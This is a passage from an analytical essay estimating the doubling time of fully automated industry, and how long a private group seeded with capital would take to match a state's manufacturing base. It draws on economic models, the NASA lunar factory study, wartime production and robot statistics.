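On the other hand, Binder has assumed that factories keep their present methods, which engineers designed for human workers. Automated plants could do without offices, canteens and driver's cabs. In the third part of the series, he estimates that such changes, along with cheaper short-lived equipment and some older production methods, would raise the rate to between 1 and 2 a year. He is most confident about the gain from removing what only people need, which raises one version of the estimate from 0.68 to 0.88. The other gains depend on how much cheaper engineers could make each kind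 of equipment, and he calls his figures for that uncertain.

### Ore and electricity

Growth also uses up the best mineral deposits, so mines need more capital per tonne. Binder finds that this matters little for metals. Doubling the capital that all mining needs, including oil and gas, lowers the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.70, mostly because of oil and gas. Oil is the main limit, because he estimates that the remaining reserves could support little more than one doubling of the world's capital stock. The running case needs much less than that, since its target is about a sixth of American private capital other than housing. Depletion would become a problem only if the group grew well beyond that target or if many others did the same.

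Replacing fossil fuels has a larger effect, because solar plants, batteries and reactors need more capital per unit of energy. At the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory's projected 2030 costs, solar power with four hours of battery storage lowers the growth rate to 0.45 a year, for a doubling time of 1.5 years. Nuclear power lowers it to 0.50, for a doubling time of 1.4 years. Growth also slows in the two-industry economy. If power stations need 4 units of capital per unit of energy instead of 2, total capital per machine rises from 1.4 to 1.8, and the growth rate falls to 0.51.

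Binder's summary figure of 0.70 understates this penalty because it uses doubled mining costs to stand for both poorer ores and a renewable grid. When he models an electrified economy directly, he gets a much worse 0.45 to 0.50. The August essay is closer to the direct result, putting the doubling time of an electrified economy nearer two years than one. A group that burned gas would avoid the penalty.

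### Waiting for buildings

The construction lag is the delay between committing resources to a plant and getting output from it. A machine that a factory finishes today may not start work for months, and a new building may not open for years. Prices already include some of the cost of this delay, because investors charge interest while they wait. At 5% interest, a two-year wait adds about 10% to the cost of capital, but at a growth rate of 0.8, the same resources could have more than doubled in that time.

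A one-industry model shows how this lowers the rate. Suppose that each unit of capital produces a units of new capital a year, and that each new unit starts work after a lag of L years. The capital that starts work today is what the smaller stock of L years ago produced. On a steady path, that stock was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−g × L), which gives

g = a × e^(−g × L)

The unknown g appears on both sides, so one guesses a value, puts it into the right side, and repeats with the result until the value settles. With a = 0.79 and no lag, the growth rate is 0.79. A lag of six months lowers it to 0.59, and a lag of two years to 0.37. With the two-year lag, doubling the machines' productivity would raise the rate only to 0.54. Short lags reduce the rate only a little, but when the lag is long compared with the doubling time, better machines help much less than faster building.

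Binder's full model gives a milder result than this, because structures make up only about half of the capital and other equipment arrives sooner. He starts from the emergency rate with priced labour and lets equipment take 0.1 years, a little over a month:

| Lag for structures | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.92 years |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.99 years |
| 6 months | 0.66 | 1.05 years |
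| 1 year | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| 2 years | 0.48 | 1.4 years |

The lag in the table is about half the building time, because spending is spread over the project, from the foundations to the equipment installed just before opening. A factory that takes two years to build therefore belongs in the one-year row. Most factories now take one to two years, though Tesla's Shanghai plant took 168 days. Binder thinks that robot crews working around the clock could finish in three to six months, which would cut the lag to two to three months. Even with today's usual building times, the doubling time in his model stays below 1.5 years.

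The third part of the series gives each industry its own lag, with extra time for commissioning plants such as chip factories. The rate is 0.68, compared with 0.63 for a version of the simple model with lags of six months for structures and 1.2 months for equipment, so the more detailed lags make little difference. They include no time for permits and are based on the fastest building speeds anyone has demonstrated. A group that has to apply for planning permission or a grid connection would need to add those delays.

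### Reinvesting less than everything

All of these rates hold only if the owners reinvest the whole surplus left after replacing worn-out capital. If they reinvest a share s of it, the growth rate is multiplied by s. Reinvesting half cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.40 per year and lengthens the doubling time from 0.88 years to about 1.75 years (21 months), close to the 20 months in Binder's August essay.

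To estimate what a whole society would choose, Binder uses a standard model by the economist Frank Ramsey, in which people weigh consumption now against more consumption later. The chosen growth rate is

g = (r − ρ) / θ

where r is the von Neumann rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Studies put θ between about 1 and 2. Binder's published rates fit θ = 1.5 and a discount rate of 10% a year. After doubled mining costs and average lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures, his emergency rate is 0.59. With Ramsey saving it falls to 0.32, a doubling time of 2.2 years. At 168 hours a week the rate falls from 0.95 to 0.57, which means 1.2 years.

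A private group focused on growth would not choose its savings in this way, since it has no population to feed. It may still have to sell part of its output to pay for chips, land, lawyers and interest on loans. If those costs took half of the surplus, the 0.59 would fall to about 0.30 and the doubling time would be 2.3 years. For a small seed that buys much of its equipment, the share of the surplus spent outside the group could matter more than the choice of factory design.

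### Objections

Readers of Binder's posts asked who would buy all these goods, since production today exists because a final buyer wants the product. Another reader replied that factories building factories need no customers, as long as their owner wants more. This answer suits the running case better than a national economy, because a group that wants industrial power is its own customer for everything except what it must sell to pay outsiders.

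Another reader pointed out that four hours of batteries cannot make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed. His solar figure is therefore too fast for a group that relies only on solar power and wants to work through the night.

Full automation may also not happen at all. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Binder himself argues that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not come, and that they may be right. The economists Trammell and Korinek agree that growth would be fast if it did come. They find that automating production alone, so that machines can copy themselves, would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

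The most serious technical objection concerns chips. One reader thought that the most advanced chip factories would be the main bottleneck, perhaps at the fourth doubling rather than the first, because doubling their output every year with current technology would be difficult. Binder replied on the forum, as djbinder, that his rates describe how fast industry could grow with today's technology once the mix of industries suits growth, not how fast it could grow from what exists today. He argued that chips would be a small part of total capital in that economy, even at pessimistic prices, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long delivery times. He admitted that he had not studied chips in detail and that his broad industry categories might hide a shortage.

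The reader was not convinced that more spending could overcome long lead times in an industry as complex as chipmaking. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, a forum post, reports that the Dutch company ASML makes about 65 extreme-ultraviolet machines a year, which print the finest patterns on chips, and that customers wait 12 to 18 months for one. The post argues that this limit would remain even if AI did all the engineering, as long as there were no humanoid robots to do the physical work. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, attributes the limits on chip output over the next decade to a shortage of skilled people, which full automation would remove by assumption.

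Binder leaves order backlogs out of his lags because they measure the length of the queue rather than the time it takes to build something. That is right for an economy in which ASML and its suppliers double along with everyone else, but the private group in the running case has to join ASML's waiting list. A commenter suggested that older kinds of chips would be much easier to mass-produce, which would help with motors and sensors but less with the AI that controls them.

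How much this matters depends on how many chips the group needs. American manufacturing paid about 1.14 trillion dollars in wages in 2025, which would pay for about 16 million workers at Binder's 70,000 dollars each. At 130 workers per server, replacing them would take about 125,000 servers, containing a million AI chips and costing about 53 billion dollars. That is 1% of the 5.4 trillion dollar target, and the group could buy the chips gradually as it grew. Binder's figure for the computing needed per worker comes from an estimate of what it takes to match a human brain, with a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. If the true requirement were a hundred times his central value, the chips alone would cost about as much as all American manufacturing capital.

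## Checking the doubling time against designs and real buildups

Economic estimates put the doubling time of a fully automated industry at about a year, but they come from the accounts of industries staffed by people. Paper designs for factories that copy themselves offer a rough check, as do real industries, several of which have doubled their output in months. But the designs assume part of the answer, and every real buildup drew on an outside economy.

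### A factory on the Moon

At a 1980 NASA summer study, a team of engineers designed a factory that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself from lunar soil (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*). Its seed weighs 100 tons. Robots dig the soil, chemical plants extract the elements, casting machines and lasers make parts, and other robots assemble them under a roof of solar cells that supplies about 1.7 megawatts.

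The seed makes 100 tons of its own components in a working year, enough for one copy. The team assumed this speed, choosing one year for much the same reasons as it chose 100 tons, a mass that suited NASA's rockets and lay between the figures in earlier studies. In a companion paper, Freitas and Zachary (1981) call the one-year figure a trial value. Its match with the economic estimate of one year therefore doesn't confirm that estimate.

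The team did check whether particular machines could keep up with that schedule. The appendix *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* assumes that a typical part weighs 100 grams, so the seed contains about a million parts. A casting robot making moulds for 100 parts at a time would have 52 minutes per batch, or about 30 seconds per part. The factory also needs thin aluminium sheet for its solar cells, and commercial equipment of the time could deposit it almost nine times as fast as the schedule required. Paving had less margin, since five robots would need the whole working year to lay the floor for one seed.

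These checks cover only some of the machines. To prove that the factory could make all its own parts, the team would have needed a complete parts list, which it expected would take tens of thousands of hours to compile. It argued instead that four basic processes could make every common class of part, such as bolts, shafts, springs and pipes.

The growth table in the study allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because the lunar night cuts off solar power half the time. If each factory builds its copy alone, the number of factories doubles every two calendar years. If they all work together on the next copy, each new factory starts helping sooner, and the table lists 12,367 factories after ten working years instead of 512. Like continuous reinvestment of earnings, this cooperation shortens the doubling time, from one working year to 0.693, or 1.4 calendar years. Freitas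 and Gilbreath write that output could reach about a million tons a year in ten years, but they assume full cooperation and count working years, so it would take twenty calendar years.

### Parts from outside

Closure is the extent to which a factory can supply its own needs. Earlier studies of space factories that did not have to copy themselves put closure at 90 to 96%. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as chips, ball bearings and precision instruments. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the lunar team aimed for 100% closure of materials and parts, and included a 7-ton chip plant.

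The team achieved full closure of materials on paper by designing machines from only 18 chemical elements. The factory would then have to process 45 tons of soil for each ton of product, compared with almost 3,000 tons if it used the 84 elements in the team's estimate based on American industry. Reaching 90% closure takes only 2 to 14 tons. The last tenth requires so much more processing that Freitas and Gilbreath thought it might be cheaper to import it.

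A group on Earth would face the same choice. If bought parts made up 4 to 10% of the value of its capital, the group in the running case would have to buy $216 billion to $540 billion of parts by the time its capital reached $5.4 trillion, about half of it during the last doubling. The share would probably be higher, because the closure estimates are based on mass, and chips and bearings cost far more per kilogram than castings.

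The smallest seed that could do without such purchases is unknown, as Freitas and Zachary say. The lunar design suggests that shrinking a seed would be difficult. One type of chemical plant must weigh at least about 1,000 kilograms to work, and the 100-ton seed already uses two that weigh only 1,250 kilograms each.

Fanuc, a Japanese maker of robots and machine controls, tried something like this on Earth. Freitas and Merkle report that in January 1981 it opened a 38 million dollar plant where about 100 people supervised robots that built other robots. The company expected to produce 70 million dollars of goods in the first year and 300 million within five years, which would have been about two doublings of output. The plant lost money and eventually closed. Fanuc revived the idea in 1998, but robots in the new plant assemble other robots from parts that arrive ready-made.

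### A machinist's year

An informal estimate starts from labour instead. An engineer who wanted to design a self-copying machine shop took the price of all the machines in an ordinary shop, subtracted the price of their weight in steel, and counted the rest as machinists' wages. On that basis, one machinist would need about a year to build another shop. A professional machinist agreed with the figure, which the engineer considered weak evidence that it wasn't wildly wrong.

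By the engineer's estimate, robots would cut the copying time from a year to six months. They could work around the clock, which divides the time by four, but the engineer doubled the result because they would be clumsier than a person. The design also shrinks the machines to a fifth of their usual size. If a small machine tool moves as fast as a large one, it finishes its proportionally smaller part in a fifth of the time, which brings the copying time down to five weeks.

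The subtraction is the weak step in this estimate. The price of a machine tool includes transport, marketing and profit, so counting all of it as labour makes the doubling time too long. But the method also leaves out the steel mill, the foundry, the power station and the makers of bearings and electronics, which is the same error as measuring only the machine industry in the two-industry economy. The design shows how large this omission is, since a 50 kilogram machine needs 60 kilograms of supplied castings, electronics and other parts to copy itself.

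The engineer listed the inputs as 92% steel, 6% lubricant and 2% everything else. Critics replied that most of the difficulty lies in that 2%, and that a shop restricted to simple materials would give up methods that specialists had adopted because they were cheaper. Carbide cutting tools, for example, are expensive but outlast steel ones. Six months is therefore a reasonable guess for the doubling time of machining alone, and about a year is plausible once the suppliers have to grow too.

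### Aircraft and drones

Real buildups have speeds that nobody had to assume. The best-known is American aircraft production in the Second World War. The usual totals, rounded and including civil aircraft in the early years, are:

| Year | Aircraft built | Growth on the year before | Doubling time at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 5,900 | | |
| 1940 | 12,800 | 2.2 times | 11 months |
| 1941 | 26,300 | 2.1 times | 12 months |
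| 1942 | 47,800 | 1.8 times | 14 months |
| 1943 | 85,900 | 1.8 times | 14 months |
| 1944 | 96,300 | 1.1 times | 6 years |

The number of aircraft produced doubled almost four times in four years, and then growth slowed sharply. In that count, a trainer is equal to a heavy bomber. Because the mix shifted towards bombers, output by weight grew faster and slowed less sharply.

The aircraft makers drew most of what they needed from the existing economy. Car companies converted their plants, workers came from other jobs or from unemployment, and the government paid. Suppliers of aluminium, machine tools and electricity already existed. By 1944, little capacity was left to convert. Over the same five years, total American industrial output only somewhat more than doubled, even though the country had started with idle factories and millions of people looking for work.

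Other war industries grew at similar speeds. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, compare how fast output multiplied each year before and after a sudden jump in demand. Converted to doubling times, their figures are:

| Product | Before the jump | After the jump |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 3.1 years | 8 months |
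| US tanks, Second World War | 9 months | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 2.5 years | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | almost no growth | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | almost no growth | 16 months |
| First-person-view drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 6.6 years | 2.5 years |

Synthetic rubber grew fastest because it started from almost nothing, but it still took four years to become an industry. Denain and Rivière conclude that demand shocks multiply yearly growth factors by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. The planes, tanks and shells fall within that range, while rubber is well above it and drones are below it.

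World drone output took two and a half years to double, which looks slow next to Ukraine's buildup of first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Production there grew to more than 2 million a year from small workshops without factory lines. Ukraine's defence ministry said that it bought about 1.5 million in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025, which would be a doubling time of under eight months. The workshops could grow so quickly because they assembled motors, circuit boards and batteries that factories elsewhere, mostly in China, were already making in large numbers.

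The Ukrainian figures are less reliable than the aircraft totals. Official statements mix deliveries, factory capacity and targets, so they don't give a trustworthy curve for 2022 to 2026 or show when growth slowed.

### Industrial robots

Industrial robots are a better comparison in one respect, because the statistics measure a stock of machines rather than a year's output. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counted 4.28 million robots in factories worldwide in 2023 (*Record 4 Million Robots on Factory Floors Worldwide*, 2024) and 4.66 million in 2024 (IFR, 2025). The Bulgarian news site Таралеж put the total at about 5.08 million in 2025 (*Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*).

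The world's stock of working industrial robots has more than doubled in seven years, according to IFR's president, Jane Heffner, in InfoCom's *Στα 5 εκατ. τα βιομηχανικά ρομπότ που λειτουργούσαν παγκοσμίως το 2025* (2026). At 2025's growth rate of 9%, the next doubling would take eight years. Factories installed about 603,000 robots that year, but the stock rose by only about 416,000, so they must have retired nearly 190,000, or 4% of the stock.

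Growth in the stock of robots began to slow in 2022. New installations reached a record of about 553,000 that year, then stayed near 542,000 for two years before rising by 11% in 2025. A constant number of new robots adds a smaller percentage each year as the stock grows.

China's robot stock grew much faster. It passed 1 million during 2021 and reached 2.03 million in 2024, IFR's president at the time said in China Daily (2025), so it doubled in three to four years. Foreign suppliers contributed to this growth, since Chinese makers supplied only 57% of the robots that China installed in 2024 and 55% in 2025. China's growth has also slowed. It installed 354,000 robots in 2025, and even if it had retired none, its stock would have grown by only 17%, a doubling time of more than four years. The European Union's stock grew from about 390,000 in 2015 to 712,000 in 2025, which implies a doubling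 time of more than eleven years.

These are the speeds at which companies chose to buy robots, and today's robots can do only some jobs. The speeds don't show how fast the makers could have built robots.

### Humanoid robots

Output of humanoid robots has grown much faster. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025, and that output had doubled every six months since 2022. On that trend, output would have been about 4,000 in 2024 and 250 in 2022. The count depends on the definition. Таралеж reports an IFR figure for 2025 of about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use.

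Denain and Rivière call this trend probably anomalous. The number of machines can grow from a few hundred to a few thousand without much new industry, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing rather than for work. Carmakers that are testing them usually have fewer than ten. Existing factories can also raise their output. Agility Robotics, an American company, makes between 150 and 500 humanoids a year in a plant designed for 10,000. Denain and Rivière assume that the plant will reach only about 6,000, but that would still be 12 to 40 times current output, or 3.6 to 5.3 doublings, without another building.

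No reliable count for 2026 exists yet. Bank of America forecast 90,000 deliveries for the year and 1.2 million in 2030. That would mean a doubling time of under five months from the 2025 estimate to 2026, then almost 13 months until 2030, so growth slows even in this optimistic forecast.

Suppliers explain part of the difference between companies. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* notes that many humanoid parts overlap with those of electric cars, which China already makes in large numbers. Tesla designed almost every part of its Optimus robot from scratch. Elon Musk said that "there is no existing supply chain" for it, and by July 2026 the company had not disclosed any verified production units from its new line, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Eighteen months earlier, Musk had predicted thousands of Optimus robots in Tesla's own factories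 by the end of 2025.

Denain and Rivière also looked at what would limit growth if robots could suddenly do most manual work. They assumed unlimited demand and money, but ordinary engineers and factory workers, and left out robots that build robots. Most parts, such as cameras, batteries and bearings, would not limit production. Precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, would run short first. If all reducer makers supplied only humanoids, their current output would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year, five doublings above the 2025 level.

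A Chinese company in a hurry could build a new factory in six to nine months, while Western projects usually take two years or more. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, built by roughly 40,000 workers and staffed by another 40,000 to 120,000.

In Denain and Rivière's scenario, demand jumps at the end of 2027, when manufacturers are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. They think 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Reaching these levels would take three to six doublings, at 9 to 12 months each for the lower range and 6 to 8 months each for the higher. They forecast much slower growth for the reducer makers under present expansion plans, with a doubling about every two years. Robot output can grow faster than its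 suppliers for a while because it starts so far below their capacity.

### Doublings on record

Putting the buildups side by side shows how their speed depends on what they include.

| Buildup | Doubling time | Growth | Doublings in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots made per year, 2022–2025 | 6 months | 250 to 16,000 | 6 |
| US aircraft made per year, 1939–1943 | 11 to 14 months | 5,900 to 85,900 | 3.9 |
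| China's stock of industrial robots, 2021–2024 | 3 to 4 years | 1 to 2 million | 1 |
| US industrial output, 1939–1944 | about 4 years | somewhat more than doubled | just over 1 |
| World stock of industrial robots, 2018–2025 | just under 7 years | 2.4 to 5.1 million | 1 |

The doubling times of a year or less are for single products, which drew parts, plants and workers from a much larger economy. American industry as a whole is the closest thing here to a system that has to supply itself, and it took about four years to double, even with wartime demand, government money and plenty of spare labour. None of the buildups comes near the 12.4 doublings of the running case.

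An estimate of about one year for an automated industry could still be right despite the slow cases, because wartime America eventually ran out of workers and the estimate assumes that machines would replace them. But the estimate has no precedent, and anyone who cites aircraft or humanoid robots to support it has to explain who would make the parts.

A group that starts with 1 billion dollars of capital would also be surrounded by a large economy. As long as it had money to spend, it could buy machine tools, chips and bearings from existing suppliers, and its first few doublings might take months, like those of the aircraft makers. It could not keep doubling that fast until it matched American manufacturing, because a group that large would need more parts than its suppliers could spare.

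## Turning doublings into years

If the doubling time stays constant, the total time is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time. The table shows how many years three seeds would take to match the $5.4 trillion of American manufacturing capital.

| Doubling time | 100 billion dollar seed (5.8 doublings) | 1 billion dollar seed (12.4 doublings) | 10 million dollar seed (19.0 doublings) |
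|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| 6 months | 2.9 | 6.2 | 9.5 |
| 1 year | 5.8 | 12.4 | 19.0 |
| 2 years | 11.5 | 24.8 | 38 |
| 6 years | 35 | 74 | 114 |

Input-output tables imply a doubling time of roughly one year for a fully automated economy. Two years would suit a group that runs on solar or nuclear power, or that uses half its surplus to buy things it cannot make. Six months is about the theoretical limit for plants that run continuously and have no labour costs. A six-year doubling time is slightly faster than the world's stock of industrial robots has been growing. Nothing on record supports three months, since even wartime synthetic rubber took five months to double.

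Seeds of very different sizes can match a state's industrial base in about the same time if the smaller one doubles faster. A $100 billion seed that doubles every two years needs 11.5 years, while a $1 billion seed that doubles every year needs 12.4. Both times start when the seed can copy itself, so they exclude the time needed to build it.

### Money from outside

The table assumes that the group lives on its own output from the first day. A real group would probably go on raising money from investors, lenders or another business it owns. Suppose that I dollars a year flow in at a steady pace. The capital K then grows by its own surplus plus the new money:

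dK/dt = g × K + I

To solve this, follow each dollar. A dollar that arrives at time u has t − u years left to grow, so by time t it has become e^(g × (t − u)) dollars. Adding up all the dollars that arrived between the start and time t gives (I / g) × (e^(g × t) − 1). The seed K0 has meanwhile grown as before, so the total is

K(t) = K0 × e^(g × t) + (I / g) × (e^(g × t) − 1)

Collecting the terms that grow shows what the stream does:

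K(t) = (K0 + I / g) × e^(g × t) − I / g

The last term soon becomes negligible, so a steady stream acts like an extra seed of I / g in the ordinary growth formula. At a doubling time of one year, g is 0.693, so 1 / g is 1.44 years. A stream of 1 billion dollars a year, even if it continues indefinitely, is therefore worth the same as 1.44 billion dollars on the first day.

In the running case, the stream raises the effective seed from 1 billion to 2.44 billion dollars. Since log2(2.44) is about 1.3, the group saves 1.3 doublings and finishes in 11.1 years instead of 12.4. For larger streams, the exact time to reach a target M is

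t = (1 / g) × ln((M + I / g) / (K0 + I / g))

With a 1 billion dollar seed and a target of 5.4 trillion, this gives the following times in years:

| Outside money per year | Doubling time 6 months | Doubling time 1 year | Doubling time 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 12.4 | 24.8 |
| 1 billion dollars | 5.8 | 11.1 | 20.9 |
| 10 billion dollars | 4.7 | 8.5 | 15.0 |
| 100 billion dollars | 3.1 | 5.3 | 8.6 |

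Outside money saves more time for a group that grows slowly. One billion dollars a year saves almost four years if the group doubles every two years, but less than five months if it doubles every six months. A slow group's own factories add little in the early years, so outside money makes up more of its growth.

Early payments provide most of the benefit. At a doubling time of one year, a dollar that arrives after one year is worth as much as 50 cents on the first day, and one that arrives after three years is worth as much as 12.5 cents. The first year's payments therefore provide half the benefit of the whole stream, and the first three years' payments provide seven eighths. A group that stopped raising money after three years would finish only about six weeks later than one that raised it to the end. If investors paid all 11.1 billion dollars at the start instead of over 11.1 years, the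 group would finish in 8.8 years.

The group could easily repay its lenders if its growth rate held up. If it borrowed 1 billion dollars a year at 10% interest and repaid nothing until it reached its target, it would owe about 20 billion dollars and own capital worth 5.4 trillion dollars at original prices. If the cost of its machines halved every three doublings, they might by then sell for an eighteenth of their original price, but the capital would still be worth about 300 billion dollars. The group's problem would be finding lenders who believe in the growth rate at the start, when it has little evidence to show them.

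A fixed yearly bill of C dollars, for lawyers, rent or a minimum order of chips, enters the formula as a negative stream and reduces the effective seed by C / g. A bill of 500 million dollars a year would shrink the effective seed in the running case to 280 million dollars and delay the finish by 1.8 years. A bill of 693 million dollars would take the group's entire surplus, and it would never grow. The same bill would hardly affect a seed of 100 billion dollars. Some costs of running an industrial group don't shrink with its size, which is one more reason to doubt very small seeds.

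### Starting from nothing

Binder used a toy model of this kind to ask how quickly an automated sector could overtake a whole economy. The existing economy has a yearly output Y. Investors divert a share s of that output, every year, into factories staffed only by robots. The new sector starts with no capital and reinvests everything it makes. The stream I is therefore s × Y, and the capital of the new sector is

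K(t) = (s × Y / g) × (e^(g × t) − 1)

Let v be the capital that an economy needs per unit of yearly output. The new sector produces as much as the old economy once its capital reaches v × Y, and total output has then doubled, if the old economy has stood still in the meantime. Call that moment T. Setting K(T) equal to v × Y, the Y on each side cancels, which leaves

e^(g × T) = 1 + g × v / s

T = (1 / g) × ln(1 + g × v / s)

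The time does not depend on the size of the economy, so a small country and a large one that diverted the same share would take equally long.

Binder started his estimate of the share from American private investment, which is about 18% of GDP. About 13% of GDP goes to physical things such as structures, equipment and housing. He took this as a rough upper limit, since an automated industry could not use most of what the rest of the economy makes. Output doubles in about five years with 13% of GDP and in about twelve with 0.1%.

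A stream 130 times smaller takes only about 2.4 times as long, because the money sets the size of the effective seed and the time depends on the logarithm of that size. With the round numbers g = 0.6 and v = 3, the times are 4.5 and 12.5 years, within about half a year of Binder's answers. The expression inside the logarithm is about 15 at 13%, or 3.9 doublings, and about 1,800 at 0.1%, or 10.8 doublings. The smaller stream therefore needs seven more doublings to grow by the extra factor of roughly 120, which adds about eight years at 1.2 years per doubling. If the larger stream needed 20 years instead of five, the smaller one would still take eight years longer, and the ratio between the two times would be even smaller.

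A private group could not divert 13% of GDP, because that would mean taking over all the country's building and equipment, including its housing. But 0.1% of American GDP is about 30 billion dollars a year, around a seventh of what companies spent on factory buildings in 2025. The group also only has to match manufacturing, whereas Binder's target is the entire economy. If its capital doubled every year, a group that started with nothing and received 30 billion dollars a year would match American manufacturing capital in 7.0 years. With 1 billion a year it would need 11.9 years, slightly less than a group with a 1 billion dollar seed and no further money.

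The toy model assumes that money turns into machines at once and at today's prices. Binder expects investors to bid against others for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods in the short run. If prices doubled, 13% of GDP would buy only as much as 6.5% does now, and with the same round numbers the time would rise from 4.5 to 5.6 years. In his more detailed model of 71 industries, electricity generation doubles in about four years, so the toy model is not far off for a country. A small group would be less likely to push up prices at first, but it would still have to wait for delivery.

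In the model, the new sector also depends less on outside money over time. Its own surplus is g × K, and its share of all the money going into new capital is 1 − e^(−g × t). Whatever the size of the outside stream, the sector pays for half of its own growth after one doubling time, seven eighths after three, and more than 99% after seven.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) studies this change for a whole economy in which workers, owners of capital and owners of "artificial labour" each save part of their income. An economy can become increasingly automated while still relying on workers' savings to pay for the machines. The paper defines breakaway as the stage at which capital and artificial labour generate enough saving to maintain the automated system and pay for its further growth.

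Binder's toy model has no such threshold because it assumes that g is positive from the start. A threshold appears if the owners reinvest too little to replace what wears out. If they reinvest 5 cents a year per dollar of capital while 9 cents' worth wears out, the growth rate is −0.04. A steady 1 billion dollars a year from investors can then support at most 1 / 0.04 = 25 billion dollars of capital, and the stock levels off as it approaches that limit. A company in this position that builds robot factories year after year with investors' money may look like the beginning of a takeover. Its total capital doesn't distinguish the two cases, since the stock grows at first in both. The difference is whether the stock would still grow if the investors left.

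### A target that grows

So far the state's industry has stood still. If it grows too, the group has to grow faster than the state, and only the difference in speed closes the gap. Let the group double every Ts years and the state every Tt years. In one year the group completes 1 / Ts doublings and the state 1 / Tt, so the gap shrinks by the difference. To close N doublings takes

time = N / (1 / Ts − 1 / Tt)

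A state whose industry grows 3% a year doubles it in about 23 years. In the running case, the group then needs 12.4 / (1 − 1/23.4), or about 13 years, instead of 12.4. By that time, American manufacturing capital would have grown from 5.4 to 7.9 trillion dollars. Faster states change the answer much more:

| The state's industry | Group doubles every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years | Every 6 years |
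|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 6.2 | 12.4 | 24.8 | 74 |
| Grows 3% a year | 6.3 | 13.0 | 27.1 | 100 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 6.5 | 13.8 | 31 | 186 |
| Doubles every 5 years | 6.9 | 15.5 | 41 | never |
| Doubles every 2 years | 8.3 | 24.8 | never | never |
| Doubles every year | 12.4 | never | never | never |

Ordinary growth in the state's economy delays a slow group much more than a fast one. Growth of 3% a year delays a group that doubles every six months by less than two months, and one that doubles every six years by 26 years.

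The 24.8 years against a state that doubles every two years should not be taken literally, because the state's industry would also double 12.4 times in that period and reach about 29,000 trillion dollars. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that building the capital for an economy four times the present size, only two doublings, would use up most of the oil reserves. Other fuels would last longer, but with present methods twelve doublings would multiply the demand for energy and materials several thousand times. A group that grows only twice as fast as the state would probably not catch up before this kind of growth ended for both.

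If both sides grow at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* makes this point about countries, which have doubled their output roughly every 30 years in recent history. Outgrowing others requires a faster rate, and the essay's main argument relies on growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger. The constant rates used here leave out that effect. According to a short appendix, a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the rest of the world, but the possibility is still "strikingly plausible".

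According to Forethought, Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. That is three doublings relative to everyone else, a quarter of what the running case needs, and it took generations. The essay adds that a similar increase would put the United States at about 70% of the world economy. The US share is already about a quarter, so it can't rise eightfold, and the eight has to apply to the size of the American economy relative to the rest of the world. An economy 0.3 times the size of the rest would become 2.4 times its size, which is a 70% share. The formula above also compares the group with everyone else's factories, so the target should exclude the group's own factories, even though official statistics would include them.

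If the group raises money by selling robots to other manufacturers, it also helps the state's industrial base grow. Suppose that the state's industry would otherwise grow 3% a year, and that sales bring the group 1 billion dollars a year. The sales would have to cut the state's doubling time from 23 years to seven to cancel out the group's gain. Selling 1 billion dollars of equipment a year is too little to do that to an industry with 5.4 trillion dollars of capital. The danger is that buyers take the robots apart and build their own, since they would start from a much larger industrial base than the group's.

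A narrow target can grow faster than a wide one. The state's arms industry may be only 8.1 doublings from the seed, but it can grow by taking over car plants, as American aircraft production did when it doubled about once a year in the early 1940s. A group that doubles every year would get no closer to an arms industry growing at that speed. The conversion can continue for up to 4.3 doublings, at which point every factory makes weapons and the target is the full 5.4 trillion dollars. Using the narrow target therefore means assuming that the state does not react during the eight years the group needs to reach it.

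### Head starts

If two equal countries both double every T years, and one begins L years before the other, it stays 2^(L / T) times as large once both are growing. The two-year head start that Binder describes makes the first country four times as large if both double every year, but only 2.3 times as large if both reinvest half their output and double every 20 months.

The same two-year lead does little for a private group that starts far behind. Its seed of 1 billion dollars grows to 4 billion, and the state, which then also begins to double every year, still has 1,350 times as much. The group would need a lead of 12.4 years, the entire length of the buildup, to match the state. With a seed of 100 billion dollars, it would need 5.8 years.

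A state may also react late and slowly. Suppose its industry does not grow for six years, and then the state, alarmed by the group, begins to double it every two years. By then the group has grown to 64 billion dollars and is 6.4 doublings behind. It now gains only half a doubling a year on the state, so catching up takes another 12.8 years. The total is 18.8 years, against 12.4 if the state had never reacted.

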